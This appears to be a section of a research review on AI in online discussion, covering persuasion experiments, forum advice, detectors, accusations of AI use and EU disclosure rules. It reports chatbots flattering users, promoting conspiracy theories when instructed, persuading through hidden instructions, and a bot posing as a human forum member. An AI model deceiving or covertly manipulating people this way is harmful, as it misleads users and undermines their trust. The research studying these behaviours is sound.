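Larger studies of sycophantic chatbots, which flatter users and take their side, suggest a less favourable effect on later conversations. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had discussed a conflict with such a chatbot were 10% less willing to repair it than those who had used a less flattering one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 592 people discussed a personal situation with a chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic version expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort, and felt more strongly that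 they had already talked about the situation enough.

These studies measured intentions and expectations about personal problems, while Song and colleagues recorded people actually talking with a stranger about a policy question, so the results may all be correct. The feeling of having talked enough could affect public discussion, because people who have it may not post at all.

### From private belief to public posts

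*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot debunked it. The standard GPT-4o produced similar changes. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, promoting the theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking worked about as well as before.

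The fourth experiment, with 1,272 participants and four newer models, also measured what people would say in public. Participants wrote one social media post about the theory before the chat and another after it, and rated how likely they would be to share each. Five language models scored each post's stance, and the researchers counted people as willing to post for or against the theory if they rated their likelihood of sharing above 50 out of 100.

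| Model | Belief after promotion (points) | Belief after debunking (points) | Willing to post for the theory after promotion (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | +4.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | +8.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory even when told to promote it. The other three models substantially increased belief in the theory, but none clearly increased people's willingness to post in favor of it. Debunking changed both belief and willingness to post. Across all four models, it reduced the share of people willing to post for the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share willing to post against it by 22.2 points.

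Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. That is plausible, and the gap between debunking and promotion persisted among people whose beliefs had not moved in the chatbot's direction. The consent form may also have made participants more cautious, since it warned that information in the study might be inaccurate.

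In the full sample, debunking shifted posts 28 times as much as promotion did, but GPT-5.2's refusals to promote the theories inflate that ratio. Among conversations in which the chatbot followed its instructions, the ratio was about three.

If people behave the same way on real platforms, threads will contain little trace of the false beliefs that chatbots have encouraged. Counting posts would then miss most of the change in people's beliefs, whereas in the writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues it would have overstated how much opinions changed.

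Participants in Costello and colleagues' experiment did not publish anything, because the researchers considered it unethical to have people spread conspiracy theories. The participants were not trying to impress followers or replying to an angry thread. They might post a theory more readily among people who already believe it, where they would risk little by sharing it.

### Did correction undo the effect?

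After the chatbot promoted a theory, the researchers told participants it might have lied. A second chatbot then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points from its peak and ended 5.8 points below where it started. In the later experiments, corrections also reversed the increase in belief.

So the effect on belief was reversible, at least for the few minutes the study covered. Participants did not write another post after the correction, so the experiment did not test whether the correction would have changed what they said in public.

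The correction was also made under unusually good conditions, since it came immediately and from a chatbot that had the whole earlier conversation and the instructions behind it. Someone misled in a private chat may never learn of the error, and other people in a thread can't rebut claims they haven't seen. A correction that changes someone's mind also does not remove what they have already posted.

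### Open and hidden persuasion

The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues compared a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against people's views on universal basic income with a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the researchers' own chatbot. The open conversation was part of the final survey, for people who had used an ordinary version of the chatbot until then.

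The researchers converted the results into levels of support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The hidden arguments shifted support by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% interval: −1.6 to 3.7). The open conversation shifted it by 21 points (95% interval: 17 to 25).

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to the hidden version never encountered the hidden arguments. This happened even though participants were paid for having at least ten conversations a week, and the researchers added news stories and suggested topics partway through to create more openings.

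But low exposure explains only part of the difference. Adjusting for it doubles the estimated effect of the hidden arguments to 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had the most openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats had the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded.

Timing also favored the open conversation, because participants gave their opinions right after it but could have received the hidden arguments weeks earlier. Among people whose chats had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure, though this group may have differed in other ways. Even effects from long conversations fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI's effect fell from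 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

The open conversation was also longer, more recent and entirely about basic income, so the comparison doesn't show that hiding an attempt to persuade makes it weaker. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested hidden persuasion in a conversation that stayed on the subject. Its 336 participants discussed US defense spending with a chatbot without being told that it might be trying to steer them. Those whose chatbot favored higher spending ended up 0.43 points further in that direction on an eight-point scale than those with a neutral chatbot. The chatbot that favored cuts had no clear effect compared with the neutral one.

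If anything, telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them seems to make it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found this effect. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) warned conspiracy believers that the AI would try to change their minds and saw no clear reduction in persuasion, but their experiment could have missed a moderate one.

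Hidden persuasion can also hurt the company behind the chatbot. Participants in the eight-week study rated the version with hidden instructions as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could make its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, but users would then be more likely to notice the persuasion.

### What this implies for short replies

Several experiments suggest that length is not the main problem for AI replies in a thread. These replies are usually short, so they might seem closer to the hidden arguments than to the open conversation. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation in the hidden version and 212 in the open one.

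In *Just the Facts*, one message tailored to the participant's reasons for believing a conspiracy theory had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation (interval 58–101%). Roughly halving the AI's side of the conversation, from 1,226 words to 588, did not detectably reduce the conversation's effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message, so the message had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect or slightly more.

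Very short replies can also persuade people if there are enough of them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limiting the AI to about 55 words per message, at human typing speed, reduced its effect of roughly 14 points by 4.2 points. Those conversations lasted more than six turns, so we can't infer the effect of a single 55-word reply from them.

The content of the reply seems to matter more. When *Just the Facts* tested a chatbot that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the usual version. A reply that answers the original poster's reasons with relevant facts could therefore have much of the effect of a private conversation on that person. A joke, a verdict without reasons, or a political aside in a thread about something else probably would not.

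### From a private chat to a public thread

Lack of attention is probably the largest obstacle to applying these results to public threads. Researchers paid people to take part, and the conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* lasted a median of 14 minutes. A typical Grok reply on X gets only a few dozen views. If only one in 20 people who saw a post read the reply, and the reply moved those readers by 10 points, the average effect on everyone who saw the post would be half a point.

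Private exchanges are also much longer than public ones. In Costello and colleagues' posting experiment, the chatbots wrote an average of about 2,580 words per conversation and could answer each new doubt, which a single reply in a thread cannot do.

People can change their minds in a private chat without anyone noticing, but an original poster in a public thread has to concede in front of others and may prefer to keep arguing or leave. Other readers don't have to defend anything, which could make them easier to persuade, but they may have their own reasons for their views that a reply tailored to the original poster doesn't address. The private experiments had no onlookers, so they didn't test these effects.

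Opposing replies in a thread could weaken an AI's argument or correct its mistakes, which people in private chats are poor at spotting. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Someone in a thread who knows the subject can point out a false claim to other readers, though many may leave before the correction appears.

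In the network experiment by Proma and colleagues, the bot moved participants' beliefs even though they also read other people's responses, so competing messages don't necessarily cancel an AI's influence. But the researchers chose which messages each participant saw, and nobody could reply to the bot directly.

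## AI answers in health, legal and other advice forums

People who have asked a chatbot about a lease or a blood test may then ask a forum about the same problem. Some paste in the chatbot's answer, while others describe it and ask whether it is right. A thread that only describes the answer may contain no AI-written text, so a program that searches for such text would miss it. AI answers also reach forums through bots that reply to posts directly.

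### How Reddit users check legal advice from AI

In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied 153 Reddit posts from January 2023 to January 2026 in which people described using AI for their own legal problems. The posts came from three legal forums, including r/legaladvice, and three AI forums, including r/ChatGPT.

In 77.1% of the posts, people had used AI to draft documents such as demand letters and court filings. They had used it for legal research in 40.5%, for strategy in about a third, and for document review also in about a third. Debts, consumer disputes, family matters and housing were the most common subjects.

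Of the posters, 17.3% reported checking the AI's advice against another model, an official source or a professional. One made several models "argue with each other". In 19.6% of the threads, posters asked the forum to judge the advice while they could still change course. At least 63% of posters therefore reported neither kind of check. Some of them may have checked without mentioning it, so the share who acted on unchecked advice is probably lower.

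Owens and colleagues argue that people rely on AI without a lawyer when they cannot afford one and the AI's text looks like a lawyer's work. They lack the expertise to judge whether the advice is correct. A professional appearance can be enough to get results. One landlord waived a fee minutes after receiving a formal letter that cited the law. But 13.1% of the posts described invented or incorrect law or citations, and one user nearly failed to deliver court papers to a defendant after trusting an address the AI had made up.

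The researchers identified overreliance on AI without a lawyer in 9.5% of posts from 2025 and January 2026, and in none of the 17 posts from 2023. With so few posts from 2023, the rise could be due to chance. The posts are also a poor guide to how well AI advice works, because people who win are probably more eager to post about it. In disputes with an identifiable opponent, about 53 posters described a good outcome and five described a bad one.

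A language model sorted the 4,993 replies that people wrote to these posts. The table shows the main types.

| Reply | Legal forums (267 replies) | AI forums (4,726 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed the substance | 65.9% | 11.3% |
| Off topic | 9.7% | 33.0% |
| Skeptical | 9.7% | 8.5% |
| Supportive | 1.5% | 12.3% |
| Questioned whether the post was genuine | 0.4% | 8.1% |

Members of the legal forums mostly discussed the legal problem, but they wrote only about one in twenty of the replies. The AI forums had more substantive replies in total (535, compared with 176), though these were scattered among thousands of others. Twenty posts drew 82.5% of all reactions. The labels record what a reply was about, not whether it was correct, so they don't show how often members of either kind of forum caught a mistake.

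### A lymphoma forum that rarely judges the AI

House086 is a Chinese forum for lymphoma patients and their families, with more than 166,000 members. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (He, 2026) analyzed 337 of its threads in which members brought up AI after ChatGPT's release. Most of these members described AI favorably, but 16.9% felt overwhelmed by its answers.

In 73.3% of the threads, nobody who replied commented on the AI. Excluding threads where the poster got no useful response lowers this to 68%. Many posters had mentioned AI only in passing and weren't asking for opinions on it, so it was often reasonable for repliers not to comment on it.

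A better test is the 76 threads in which members asked others to weigh conflicting advice, which nearly always included advice from AI. Replies at least partly addressed the poster's request in 93% of these threads, but did not address the AI in 71%. One caregiver had received contradictory suggestions from two chatbots about whether to continue a treatment after a side effect. Other members described how they had handled similar problems, which may have helped the caregiver. They did not say which chatbot was right, so the thread did not help later readers judge the chatbots.

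Members could be very good at judging AI advice when they tried. In one thread, a doctor had advised against a treatment that a chatbot strongly recommended. Experienced members explained that the treatment came in two forms, only one of which was especially risky for people with weakened immune systems. Clinicians elsewhere later did what the chatbot had recommended.

Forum members could also be wrong when they challenged a chatbot's answer. Another member told a patient frightened by a chatbot's reading of a laboratory result that the AI might have misread the report. The uploaded image showed no sign of a misreading, and the result was abnormal enough to warrant concern.

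On one health forum, members who pasted in AI-written summaries of drug trials often gave no sources, and others seldom engaged with them. The forum's administrators launched their own chatbot for interpreting medical reports in 2024, but within a few months members had largely stopped mentioning it. The researcher used a language model to code the threads and checked every record, but no second person coded them independently.

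### AI replies to people seeking health advice

A medically sound reply can still be wrong for a particular forum. In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 answer posts from five Reddit forums about recovery from opioid use. They then had another model compare the answers, which they did not publish, with the forums' rules and customs. About 60% of the answers offered reassurance, but 40% offered support that did not match what the poster needed, and 35% broke the norm against telling people what to do. That norm is not universal, since members of the lymphoma forum routinely discuss treatment plans.

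Forum members may not be able to tell which replies come from AI. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) showed each of 252 UK adults three replies to health questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where moderators verify doctors' credentials. Doctors wrote some of the replies and GPT-3.5 wrote the others. The researchers removed disclaimers such as "I am not a doctor" from GPT-3.5's replies.

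Participants identified the author of 1.42 out of three replies about diabetes, no better than guessing, and 2.02 out of three about back pain. Having the condition, living with someone who had it, or training with annotated examples made no detectable difference. The gap between the two conditions may not hold for diabetes and back pain in general, because there were only three questions on each. Participants often took warmth as a sign of a human author, and more of them noticed it in the AI's diabetes replies. One suggested making an AI reply more human by removing "the vagueness, waffle and arse-covering".

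Shulman and colleagues measured attitudes in their experiment but did not test whether AI replies damage trust in a forum. Of the participants, 47.2% would be comfortable receiving health advice from AI, and 90.5% wanted to know who had developed the AI. People who trusted AI advice more were slightly better at identifying authors, but the correlation was only 0.12 and disappeared in the main analysis.

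### CASS, an early bot for unanswered posts

Researchers tested automated replies in a health forum well before ChatGPT. In August 2019, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CASS*, ran a bot for seven days on YouBaoBao, a Chinese forum about pregnancy and parenting. The bot, trained on the forum's past posts and replies, answered posts that sought emotional support or shared daily life and had gone ten minutes without a reply. A person could block unsuitable replies. The bot posed as an ordinary member, and the researchers revealed by private message after the experiment that it was a bot.

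Researchers randomly assigned 1,728 overlooked posts to receive a reply from the bot and 1,717 to receive none. To estimate changes in mood, two people rated the emotional tone of each original post and of the poster's first follow-up comment. Tone improved for 48% of posters in the bot group and 38% in the group without it, and worsened for 14% and 18%, respectively.

These percentages cover only posters who commented again (44% of those with the bot and 31% of those without). The bot may have drawn comments from people who would otherwise have stayed silent, so the two groups are not strictly comparable. A friendly comment is also weak evidence of a better mood. When the bot wished a sleepless woman a good rest, she replied that she wanted to hug it, but she may simply have been polite.

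It is less clear than Wang and colleagues suggest whether the bot encouraged other members to reply or discouraged them. They report that 25% of posts with the bot received no reply from another member, compared with 35% of those without it. But their later analysis of other members' replies covers 997 posts with the bot and 1,120 without. If those are all the posts that other members answered, 42% of posts with the bot received no reply from another member, more than the 35% without it.

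CASS also wrote as if it shared people's experiences, and the covert accounts on r/ChangeMyView later did the same. In a test before the experiment, it replied "Same here" to a mother whose baby kept her from napping.

### Are chatbots replacing the forums?

Question-and-answer sites for programmers now get far fewer new questions. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports that new questions on Stack Overflow, the best known of these sites, fell 76.5%, from 108,563 in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, to 25,566 in December 2024. On a smaller site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). The typical wait for a first answer grew from 3.35 to 12.83 hours.

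Easy questions have declined most. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had a language model rate the difficulty of Stack Overflow questions about Python. Over the three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions fell from about 33% to 7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The number of advanced questions may still have fallen. If the total fell by 76.5%, there would be about 16% fewer advanced questions despite their larger share.

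Chatbots probably caused much of this decline, but not all of the sites' problems. On the Ethereum site, the most experienced users' share of accepted answers had already dropped from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, with the largest drops for the most widely used programming languages. Chatbots have the most training material for those languages, so this pattern is consistent with people taking their questions to chatbots.

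AI may also be changing the answers that remain. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) found that wording typical of AI became more common on the network that includes Stack Overflow, partly in answers by people who were already contributing regularly before ChatGPT. These contributors may have used AI to write the answers or picked up its vocabulary elsewhere.

### Reddit's advice communities

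*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compares 26 communities that give practical advice, including r/legaladvice and r/AskDocs, with 90 hobby communities on subjects such as knitting and houseplants. Between the six months from December 2021 and the same months a year later, just after ChatGPT's release, posting in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The 95% interval excludes a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

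To check the method, Ibrahim and Zaki repeated the comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT could have had any effect. The average result for advice communities was close to zero, as it should be. Communities for casual curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, lost 18% of their posts relative to hobby communities after ChatGPT's release, but the check showed that they had been shrinking at about that rate for years.

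Steady totals could still hide a loss of human posts if AI-written ones had taken their place. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore scored 274,411 posts and 223,775 comments from 2021–22 and 2024–25 with software that estimates how machine-like a text is. Such software often misjudges individual texts, so they compared average scores. They also had several models write sample texts to see how much higher AI writing scored than human writing. The change in the share of AI text is then roughly

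change in average score ÷ score gap between AI and human text

The average score of posts in advice communities rose by 0.053 relative to hobby communities. AI-written and human-written posts differed in average score by 1.56 to 2.48, depending on the model, so the share of AI-written posts rose by about 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities. An 8.3% fall in human posts, the smallest decline that earlier research had reported for Reddit, would be compatible with the results only if this relative increase had reached 5.1 points. The estimate is below 5.1 points, but for three of the four models its margin of error extends above it.

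The more sensitive of the two detectors found no extra rise in AI text in comments. Its estimate was −0.5 points (95% interval −3.0 to 2.2) when GPT-4o supplied the sample texts. Neither detector could reliably recognize comments by two of the four models, and comments under 200 characters were too short to score.

None of this shows what share of Reddit comments AI writes. If AI had written no comments in either group in 2021–22 and 20% in both groups in 2024–25, the difference between the groups would still be zero. The post counts have the same limitation, because an equal fall in posts across advice and hobby communities would look like no change.

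Part of the contrast with Stack Overflow could come from the methods, since the Stack Overflow figures are raw counts with no comparison group. But even if Stack Overflow had been shrinking by 18% a year, like Reddit's curiosity communities, it would have lost only about a third of its questions by December 2024, so the difference between the sites is probably real.

One explanation is that people come to Reddit for more than facts. Ibrahim and Zaki note that a public question also draws answers from people who have been in the same position, and the lymphoma patients went back to their forum for such answers. Another is that Stack Overflow has stricter posting rules, so people may take a borderline question to a chatbot instead. An earlier study that Ibrahim and Zaki cite found no decline in Reddit's communities for software developers, which suggests that the type of site matters as well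 as the subject.

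## AI-written posts on LinkedIn and readers' suspicion of AI text

Ibrahim and Zaki compared average detector scores on Reddit because detectors often misjudge individual texts. These errors distort estimates of how much AI text a site contains. They also harm people when a detector or another reader mistakes their writing for AI text.

### How detectors estimate AI use

Some detectors learn from texts labeled as human or AI writing. Others use a language model to calculate how predictable a text's words are, because AI writing tends to be more predictable. Both kinds give each text a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text.

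Suppose that 5% of a site's posts are AI-written, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of human posts. Out of 1,000 posts, it flags 45 of the 50 AI-written ones and 19 of the 950 human ones, so about 30% of the flagged posts (19 of 64) are human-written. If only 1% of posts were AI-written, that share would rise to more than two-thirds.

Researchers who only need the total can correct for these errors:

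true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of AI text caught − false-positive rate)

In the example, the detector flags 6.4% of posts, and (6.4 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2) gives the correct AI share of 5%. But if the detector actually flagged 4.5% of human posts and the researchers still assumed 2%, they would report 5% when the true share was 2.2%.

AI detectors can wrongly flag many human texts. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set an open detector's threshold so that it would flag 1% of human texts in a test collection. It then flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022, when almost all text was human, and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. A commercial detector from the same developer flagged only two of 20,100 old pages, while the open one flagged 1,593 of them. Some detectors therefore wrongly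 flag very little human text, at least on web pages, but an error rate measured on one detector or one kind of text may not hold for another.

Polishing a text can also change its AI-detection score. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs of academic documents, each pair showing a text before and after professional editing. The author and content stayed the same, but some detectors gave the edited version a lower score and others a higher one.

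A detection error that barely affects an average can be serious for an individual writer. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the text as AI-generated. The author denies using AI.

### AI text on the wider web

Visokay and colleagues ran the open detector on 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026, and a second detector on the English pages. They treated flags on pages from before 2022 as errors, and used them to estimate false-positive rates for different kinds of page and correct the later figures. By August 2026, about one in four pages contained text that AI had written or edited (95% interval 22.9–24.4%). The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. It was 29.5% on .com sites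 but only about 6% on .gov and .edu sites.

This estimate does not apply to short comments. It covers only pages with at least 500 characters of text, or about 80 English words, because detectors are unreliable on shorter passages. The human Reddit comments that Chakraborty and colleagues collected averaged 34 words. A page that holds a whole comment thread can meet this minimum, but the detectors score it as one document, so the result doesn't show how many of the comments came from AI. The archive the study used also leaves out many major social media platforms.

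Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison of Reddit communities doesn't fill this gap, because it measured relative changes, not totals.

### AI scores and engagement on LinkedIn

Posts on LinkedIn, a social network for professionals, are often long enough for a detector to score. *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 995,629 public posts of at least 50 words from June 2025 to February 2026. It used the same open detector as Visokay and colleagues to give each post an AI score from 0 to 1.

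The score is not the percentage of a post that AI wrote, since LinkedIn posts from 2012 to early 2022 averaged 0.390, although hardly any can have involved AI. Recent posts averaged 0.504. The detector put 6.56% of the old posts and 23.16% of the recent ones in its highest category, "AI-generated". If it still mislabels human posts at the same rate, the correction formula gives a true share of AI-generated posts of about 18% if the detector catches all of them, and about 26% if it catches 70%. Wu and colleagues cite another 2026 estimate of more than 40% for long LinkedIn posts, so the estimate evidently depends on the detector, the length of the posts and how much AI editing counts.

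The main analysis covered 559,149 posts by 106,968 people. It compared each post with others by the same author, which rules out the possibility that popular authors use more AI as an explanation. A post that scored 0.1 higher than its author's other posts received 1.5% more engagement (comments plus reactions such as likes). For a post with the median engagement of 76, that is about one more reaction or comment. A difference of 0.1 is fairly large, because the average score has risen by only 0.114 since before ChatGPT.

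Ten features of the posts accounted for 92.4% of this association. Length accounted for the largest share, 59.9%. Posts that scored 0.1 higher were 3.0% longer on average, which corresponds to about 0.9% more engagement, given how engagement rose with length.

Links accounted for 34.0%. Posts with links received 17% less engagement, and a post that scored 0.1 higher was 11.9% less likely to have one. Since 23% of all posts had links, that is a drop of 2.7 percentage points, which adds about 0.5% to average engagement. Requests for engagement, such as asking readers to comment or follow, accounted for another 4.8%. (Formatting and tone worked slightly in the opposite direction.)

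Once the researchers took all these features into account, the AI score made almost no difference to total engagement. LinkedIn users therefore seem neither to reward nor to punish AI writing itself, perhaps because they don't recognize it.

### Did AI cause the extra engagement?

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't answer this with their data. People may take more care over posts that matter to them, such as the announcement of a new business. They may write more, leave out links and ask AI to polish the text. Such a post could attract more engagement than the author's other posts even if using AI made no difference.

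Following people over time doesn't remove this problem. Among those with at least four posts, people whose average AI score rose by at least 0.1 received 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half of their posting period, while people whose score fell by at least 0.1 received 6.4% less. But someone who starts looking for clients may begin using AI and writing more carefully at the same time, so the change in engagement may not be due to AI.

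In the experiment by Møller and colleagues, randomly assigned AI tools made comments longer, so part of the explanation is plausible. It is less certain that the added length attracts readers, because longer posts may do well simply because the people who wrote them had more to say.

Another difficulty is that the score measures how much a post resembles AI writing, and some people write that way unaided. Researchers could check whether posts with high scores already received more engagement before ChatGPT was released. If they did, style would be a better explanation than AI use. A stronger test would be to choose at random which posts an author could write with AI.

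### Why engagement does not measure debate quality

Engagement counts include every comment, whether it is a careful objection or a single word. One post in the study promised readers a way to make money on LinkedIn if they commented "TRUST". Posts that asked for comments received about 60% more comments than the same author's other posts, but one-word comments written to receive a file are not discussion.

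The researchers counted comments but did not assess their quality, so the study doesn't show whether people gave reasons, answered each other or treated each other with respect. In the experiment by Møller and colleagues, readers' ratings showed that longer comments aren't necessarily better.

LinkedIn is also an unusual place to study argument. Only 1.6% of posts by the heaviest AI users were about politics, compared with 5.9% among the lightest users. Wu and colleagues conclude that AI may make individual authors more successful while making the platform worse for everyone, but they measured only individual success.

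### Growing suspicion on r/RealOrAI

Readers who know that AI content is common may start to see it where there is none. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where people judge whether images, videos and audio clips are real. In some posts, the submitter already knows the answer and challenges others to guess. After 12 hours, a bot publishes the group's overall opinion, and then the answer if the submitter has supplied it.

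The group correctly judged 72.3% of the 285 posts that had both an opinion and an answer. Calling every post real would have been right 58% of the time. The group judged 55 of the 166 real posts (33%) to be AI but missed only 24 of the 119 AI posts (20%).

From May 2025 to April 2026, the odds of mistaking a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month. If the 33% error rate applied midway through the period, the rate rose from roughly 18% to 53%. These figures are rough because they are based on 166 posts. The group also seemed to get better at spotting AI items, though that trend narrowly missed statistical significance, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. People had probably become more inclined to answer "AI" without getting better at distinguishing AI items from real ones.

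People who submit a real photograph as a challenge have a reason to choose one that looks fake, and some of the rise could instead be because they became better at finding such photographs. The forum's members are also unusually interested in AI, and none of the posts tested their judgment of text.

Readers have fewer ways to check whether text is AI-generated than whether an image is, because a comment in a thread usually has no earlier source to find. Members of r/RealOrAI can sometimes trace an image to its source, although they did so in only 4% of the comments that gave reasons.

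### Accusations in text discussions

People accused opponents of being machines before ChatGPT existed. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) found in *You are a Bot!* that people on Twitter used the word "bot" mainly to deny that the person they were talking to was human. The accusations did not reliably identify automated accounts.

*That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (2026) tracked accusations of AI use in 25 million comments on Reddit and Hacker News, a technology forum, from 2023 to 2026. The share that used a pejorative label rose more than tenfold on both sites, and "slop" now accounts for 94% of such labels. Older terms for insincere posting, such as "shill", showed no similar rise, so people had not just become more suspicious in general.

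The researchers also compared accused comments with similar ones that nobody had accused. Features that distinguish AI text from human text did not predict which human comments people accused. They conclude that accusations increasingly serve to police who belongs in a discussion rather than to identify AI. This result covers only human comments, so it does not show how often accusers are right about comments that AI did write. If 5% of comments were AI-written and accusers did no better than chance, 95% of the comments they accused would be human-written.

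One reason for the errors is that readers disagree about what AI writing looks like, so a human writer can't avoid every sign they look for. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) examined 11,882 cases in which Wikipedia editors flagged text as AI-generated, along with survey answers from 74 students in Vermont. The students took a neutral, unemotional style as a sign of AI, while the editors were suspicious of enthusiasm and promotional language. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), some reviewers took bad grammar as evidence of AI, whereas frequent users of language models in an earlier study associated AI with perfect grammar.

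Suspicion is more useful when many people share it and look at more than a single comment. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, also by Elmas (2026), analysed over a million checks that people made between 2020 and 2023 with Botometer, a public tool that estimates whether a Twitter account is automated. Accounts that several people had checked got higher automation scores, and Twitter was more likely to suspend them. But checking an account in private is quite different from calling an opponent a bot during an argument, and most of the checks predate ChatGPT.

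### Misclassified autistic writing

Autistic writers may face more false accusations of using AI than other writers do. Autistic people have reported that both software and readers mistake their writing for AI's. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) tested the claim about software by running 59,947 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism communities and 1.5% of posts from general communities with similar personal stories.

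The detector flagged short posts more often, and posts in the autism communities were shorter, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on the first 300 words of longer posts. The detector still flagged more posts in the autism communities (1.7%) than in the general communities (1.2%), so the gap did not come from length. The difference is five more flagged posts per 1,000, or about 40% more.

The researchers did not know who was autistic and inferred it from where people posted. Some posts from recent years may also have been AI-written, in which case flagging them was correct. The bigger limitation is the detector, which OpenAI built to recognize GPT-2, a model several generations older than ChatGPT. The study gives a reason to test current detectors for the same bias, but doesn't show how they would perform.

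### Doubt about human comments

People may read a sincere comment differently if they think AI could have written it, even if no one has accused the writer of using AI. In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 people who had tried an AI tool for answering posts from online mental health communities. The tool could draft a reply or revise one the person had written. Participants rated the replies highly for empathy and clarity, and some said the tool would make them more willing to respond to distressing posts.

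They still expected it to damage trust if many people used it. One imagined members wondering, "Am I talking to a person, or just a bot?" The researchers use the term "authorship spillover" for the spread of this doubt to comments written without AI help. Better AI writing would not solve the problem, because part of the value of a supportive reply is that another person took the time to write it. One participant thought a suicidal person who discovered a reply came from AI might feel worse than if nobody had answered.

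These were predictions after a single session of about an hour, and the study did not measure trust in a community before and after such a tool arrived. The Thanksgiving discussions provide some indirect support, since most students in the threads without AI still suspected that AI was taking part. But all the students knew AI might take part, so no group expected only people.

### Do accusations derail discussions?

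There seems to be no direct evidence yet. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* comes closest, but its reported results describe the accusations and the accused comments, not what happened next in the threads.

Accusing someone of posting AI text could plausibly do harm. The accused person can't easily prove they wrote the comment, and replies about who wrote it don't address its argument. Some people may stop posting. But other members may ignore the accusation, and a correct one can save them from arguing with a program.

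The comments from Reddit and Hacker News could provide a first test. Researchers could match threads that contain an accusation with threads of similar length, subject and tone that don't, then compare how many later replies stay on the subject and whether the accused person returns. But accusations probably appear more often in threads that are already going badly, and matching may not remove that difference. Researchers could also run an experiment, inserting an accusation into some discussions at random and observing how the participants continue.

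## Labels and rules that require AI to identify itself

Readers who can't tell AI comments from human ones have to rely on disclosure. The European Union's main rule on this is Article 50 of the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Article 50 gives different duties to providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service, and deployers, who use one under their own authority. For example, a newspaper that publishes AI-written summaries is a deployer, but a person who uses AI purely for personal purposes is not.

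### What Article 50 requires

The European Commission's *Article 50* gives the official text, which contains three duties that matter for written discussions. Other duties concern deepfakes and systems that recognize emotions or sort people by biometric traits.

| Duty | Who has to comply | Applies since |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting directly with an AI | Providers | August 2, 2026 |
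| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | Providers | August 2, 2026 (December 2 for older systems) |
| Label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployers | August 2, 2026 |

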